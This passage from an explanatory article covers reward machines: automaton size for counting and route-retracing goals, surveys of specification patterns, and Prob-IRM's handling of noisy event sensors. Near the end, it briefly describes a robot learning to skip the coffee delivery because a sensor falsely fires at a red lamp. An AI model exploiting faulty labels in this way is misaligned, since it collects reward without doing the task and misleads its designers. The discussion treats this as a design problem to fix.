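This shows only that an automaton exists, not how large it must be. The 5.2 billion histories can be divided into successes and failures in 2 to the power of 5.2 billion ways. An automaton with m states and three letters has m³ᵐ possible transition tables and 2ᵐ possible sets of accepting states. For m = 60 million, this gives about 2 to the power of 4.7 billion automata, so nearly all goals within the limit need more than 60 million states. However, designers don't want random goals, and some useful ones need far fewer states.

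### What a length limit costs

Take the goal of picking up some parcels and then delivering the same number, pⁿqⁿ, where n is at most N. For N = 2, a complete automaton, which has a move for every state and letter, looks like this:

| State | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| None picked up | One picked up | Failed |
| One picked up | Two picked up | Delivered |
| Two picked up | Failed | One left |
| One left | Failed | Delivered |
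| Delivered | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

Each additional parcel adds two states, so a limit of N parcels requires the 2N + 2 states counted earlier. A limit of 100 parcels requires 202 states, which a short program can generate.

Retracing a route takes far more states. Each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 outward routes of ten moves needs its own state, and shorter routes bring the total to 1,398,101. The return trip needs the same number again, one for each list of moves still to undo, and two more states record success and failure. The complete automaton has 2,796,204 states, while the pushdown machine of Varricchione and colleagues has four.

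The automaton could still fit on a phone, since its table takes 67 megabytes with six letters and four bytes per entry. For routes of up to 20 moves, the automaton has almost three trillion states and its table takes more than 100 terabytes. A program doesn't need to store that table, because it can compute each next state from a list of the moves still to undo. That list is a stack with a height limit of 20, so someone who insists on regular goals and someone who wants a stack could end up with the same code.

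They would still describe the goal differently, and the difference matters once a run passes the limit. The automaton for ten parcels treats an eleventh pickup as a failure. If the robot moves to a larger depot, the designer has to generate a new automaton, and a table of action values for the old one has no entries for the new states. An ordinary table also treats "seven left" and "eight left" as unrelated, although the robot should usually act the same way in both. A policy that sees only the top of a stack automatically treats them alike, as the DeliverWorld tests illustrated.

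This is a reason to give the policy a small, well-chosen view of the memory. A stack makes such a view easy to define, but a designer who generates a large reward machine with a program could also provide one by telling the policy only whether any parcels are left. A finite automaton is usually a reasonable choice for counts, but for routes of more than about ten moves it is reasonable only as a compact program, and a stack is the natural way to write that program.

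### What the environment already remembers

The memory a goal requires also depends on what the environment's state includes. A reward is Markov exactly when any two possible histories that end in the same state receive the same reward for the same action and next state. Adding one sensor can be enough to meet this condition.

Suppose the robot carries its parcels on an open shelf, a camera counts them, and the depot closes as soon as the robot leaves. The reward can then be 1 for the step on which the shelf goes from one parcel to none, and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on the old and new states, and it works for any number of parcels. The set of sequences pⁿqⁿ is no simpler than before, but the state now includes the parcel count.

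If the parcels travel in a closed trailer and the state shows only the robot's position, it doesn't show how many parcels are left. The robot can make its second delivery at the same door with the same action whether it picked up two parcels or three. That delivery completes the task only if the robot picked up two, so no Markov reward can be right in both cases. The designer then needs a reward machine, or a counter if the number of parcels has no limit.

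An environment can store a route as well as a number. At every move, the robot could drop a marker that points back to the square it came from, then collect the markers on its way home. This works even if the route crosses itself, because the top marker on a square is the most recent one, which the robot needs first. However, the environment's state must include every marker on the floor, so the number of states grows about as fast as the number of stacks did. A robot that sees only the top marker on its own square has the same advantage as a policy that sees only the top of the stack.

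In an example from *LTL and Beyond* that falls between these cases, an agent must put gems from the ground into a bag, take the bag to the shed when it is full, and get an empty one. If "full" is an event, the central rule is G(full → (¬gather U deliver)), and a machine with three states is enough to track it. If the only events are gathering and delivering, the machine has to count up to the bag's capacity. If bags also vary in size and the events don't include their size, no machine, however much memory it has, can determine from those events when a bag is full.

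The program that computes the reward may have access to more information than the agent does. In a simulator, it can read the contents of the closed trailer and compute a Markov reward from the parcels there. The robot cannot see inside, so it may still need to remember the count to act well. A Markov reward therefore does not guarantee that a policy without memory can earn it.

### What engineers have written down

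Whether regular goals are enough in practice depends on which goals people want. Engineers who check programs automatically have written temporal requirements for decades. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) collected 555 requirements for hardware, communication protocols, avionics, databases and other systems from at least 35 sources. A small catalogue of patterns covered 511 (92%) of them.

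The formulas in this table apply to the whole run, as 438 of the 555 requirements did. The other 117 applied only to part of a run, such as the stretch between two events. The last column gives the size of the smallest complete automaton on finite runs.

| Pattern | Requirement | Number found | Formula | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Q follows every P | 245 | G(P → FQ) | 2 |
| Universality | P always holds | 119 | GP | 2 |
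| Absence | P never holds | 85 | G¬P | 2 |
| Existence | P holds at some point | 26 | FP | 2 |
| Precedence | P occurs only after Q | 26 | G¬P ∨ (¬P U (Q ∧ ¬P)) | 3 |
| Chains | response or precedence for sequences of events | 9 | nested versions of the above | depends on the chain |
| Bounded existence | P occurs exactly k times | 1 | k nested "until" operators | k + 2 |
| No pattern | | 44 | | |

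Every pattern can be written in LTL and is therefore star-free. The four most common kinds of requirement on whole runs, apart from precedence, need only one bit of memory. The 44 requirements that fit no pattern also came from users of finite-state tools, so they are not evidence of a need for stacks.

Robot missions seem to need similar expressive power. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) derives a catalogue of patterns from 245 requirements found in papers from four robotics venues. The catalogue now has 22 patterns, such as visiting places in order, patrolling and reacting to a stimulus. All 22 can be written in LTL, so they are star-free too, although the patrolling patterns concern infinite runs. The catalogue leaves out missions with explicit time requirements.

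Menghi and colleagues then tested the catalogue on 1,251 formal specifications, most of them from a development tool called Spectra. The patterns covered 1,154, again 92%. About 800 were rules of the form "whenever P holds, Q must hold at the same step" or "at the next step", which need two and three states respectively. The 92% somewhat overstates the original catalogue's coverage, because 442 specifications matched only trigger patterns that Menghi and colleagues added during the test. The added patterns are also star-free, so they do not change the language class.

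The requirements written in plain language caused more trouble. Two of the researchers independently read 436 of them and tried to choose patterns for each:

| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| At least one reader found it inexpressible with the patterns | 66 |
| At least one reader found it ambiguous | 102 |
| Neither found it ambiguous, but they chose different patterns | 156 |
| They chose the same patterns | 112 |

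The catalogue could express 85% of the requirements, but the readers agreed on a clear interpretation of only 26%. These percentages depend heavily on one application, which supplied 159 of the requirements and 47 of the 66 inexpressible ones. Even "visit the kitchen and the office" is unclear. It may allow either order, require an office visit after a kitchen visit, or require that and also forbid entering the office before the first kitchen visit. All three readings are star-free, and a more expressive language would not help to choose between them.

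### Counting that disappears in translation

One pattern in the robot catalogue, Fair Visit, is harder to classify. Menghi and colleagues describe it as visiting several locations so that the numbers of visits to any two differ by at most one. Their formula requires the robot to visit every location and forbids it to return to a location before visiting the next one on a circular list.

The formula and the description specify different goals. With three locations, the visits 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1 satisfy the formula, although the robot goes to location 1 three times and to location 3 only once. The visits 1, 3, 1, 2, 2 do not satisfy it, because the robot returns to location 1 before reaching location 2. But they fit the description, with two visits each to locations 1 and 2 and one to location 3, and Menghi and colleagues give this sequence as an example of a fair visit.

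If the description means that the totals must stay within one of each other throughout the run, only seven situations are acceptable: all three locations are level, or one or two of them are a single visit ahead. A small automaton can track these situations and which locations the robot has visited. If it means that only the final totals matter, the goal is not even context-free, for much the same reason as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but two counters are enough to check it.

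Dwyer and colleagues' survey contains similar compromises. They suggest the precedence pattern for the rule that a system may grant a lock only in response to a request, but note that it does not match requests to grants one to one. A run with one request and ten grants satisfies the pattern. The rule "never more grants than requests" would need a counter if the number of waiting requests had no limit. They also offer response chains for "first in, first out" rules, but only for queues of limited length.

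Even small counts are awkward to write in LTL. In an example from Dwyer and colleagues, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. Their formula nests five "until" operators to express this limit. An engineer might well leave out such a requirement or replace it with a simpler one, and the original requirement would then be missing from a survey of finished formulas.

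People also write what their tools make easy. Dwyer and colleagues compared 165 requirements that they and their associates wrote before the pattern catalogue existed with 139 they wrote afterwards. The share that applied to only part of a run rose from 5% to 33%, and every later requirement matched a pattern. The systems they were checking may have changed too, but the catalogue probably influenced what they wrote.

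The 2026 benchmarks for translating instructions into LTL have the same bias. Bayat and colleagues started from LTL formulas, and Schön and colleagues started from a fixed list of commands for a mine rover, so neither benchmark can measure how often users want something that LTL cannot express.

Varricchione and colleagues suggest three practical uses for a stack: recursive calls in programs, deliveries of any number of parcels, and search and rescue in which an agent must return by the safe route it took in. These needs are plausible, but the examples do not show how common they are. The surveys support only the narrower conclusion that engineers with finite-state tools get a great deal done with very small automata. It is unknown how many goals those engineers gave up or simplified.

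### When the difficulty is in the events

"Be polite" has one of the simplest grammars possible. If g stands for a step without rudeness, two rules generate every successful run:

P → gP, P → g

An automaton that checks whether an agent stays polite needs only two states, "polite so far" and "failed", plus a starting state if an empty conversation does not count. But nobody can define the event "rude" exactly, because the same sentence may be a joke between friends and an insult to a stranger. A developer would probably train a classifier on people's judgements and use it as the labelling function, so the automaton would receive wrong labels whenever the classifier made a mistake.

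Small error rates add up over a run. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of polite sentences, and its errors are independent, a conversation of 100 polite sentences has a 63% chance of getting the wrong reward, even though the grammar is correct.

Events with a clear definition cause trouble too. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an office grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor fires on 99% of visits to a coffee machine and stays silent on 99% of other steps. If every square is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is at a coffee machine when the sensor fires is

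(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

More than a third of the coffee reports are therefore false. The office occupies one square, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.48 that an office report is correct. If the robot gets one coffee report and later one office report, the probability that both are correct is about 0.31, but an ordinary reward machine would give the full reward for the delivery.

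Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each event and a belief about which state the reward machine is in. It also learns the machine itself, in four steps:

1. Take each recorded run, in which every event has a probability at every step, and sample several definite versions of it.
2. Turn these into training examples, and give each a penalty for leaving it unexplained, which is lower for less certain examples.
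3. Search for the machine with the lowest total of description length and penalties.
4. Train the agent with that machine, and learn a new one when a run does not seem to fit.

The penalties let the learner ignore an example that would need a complicated explanation, but it can then also discard a rare but genuine way of completing the task as noise. Prob-IRM therefore adds examples generated from the current machine to preserve paths the agent has stopped taking.

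Parac and colleagues report that their agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines, and better than agents that used recurrent networks for memory. The first version of the method, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), used tables of values and worked only in environments with discrete states. The newer version uses neural networks and also handles continuous states. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can serve as the sensor, so the approach extends to learned labels.

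However, it relies on the strong assumption that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it ended in success. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable if a supervisor, such as a person, can judge the result accurately. Someone can check whether a cup of coffee has arrived, but the designer has no accurate verdict on whether a whole conversation was polite.

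### Why a richer language does not help

Suppose the sensor misses the coffee on a successful trip, so the recorded run is nno. On another trip the robot goes to the office without coffee, and the recorded run is again nno. The first trip should earn a reward and the second should not. A formal language either contains nno or does not, so no language at any level of the hierarchy can classify both trips correctly. Adding memory to the machine that reads the run doesn't help, because the run doesn't show whether the robot had coffee.

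If the sensor's errors make every recorded run different, a learner with a rich enough language can fit every run, but only by memorising the errors. Prob-IRM favours short descriptions, which discourages this. A less expressive language can have the same effect because it has fewer ways to fit noise.

Memory helps when the run contains repeated evidence. If the coffee sensor fires twice on the same square and its errors are independent, the probability of a real coffee machine rises from 0.65 to more than 0.99. Waiting for a second report takes only a few extra states, so a regular language is enough. But many errors aren't independent. A sensor that wrongly fires at a particular red lamp will do so every time, and a robot that passes the lamp on its way to the office can learn to skip the coffee. The designer then has to improve the sensor or check the deliveries in some other way.

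Bad labels can cause more trouble for goals that need a stack or a counter than for simple ones. If the robot misses the first coffee report, it can correct the error by visiting the coffee machine again. On a return trip with 20 landmarks each way, a single misread landmark is enough to make the stack machine reject a correct run. If each landmark has an independent 1% chance of being misread, the probability of reading all 40 correctly is only 67%. To allow for errors, the stack machine would have to track several possible stacks, and two plausible readings of each landmark would produce more than a million stacks by the end of the outward trip.
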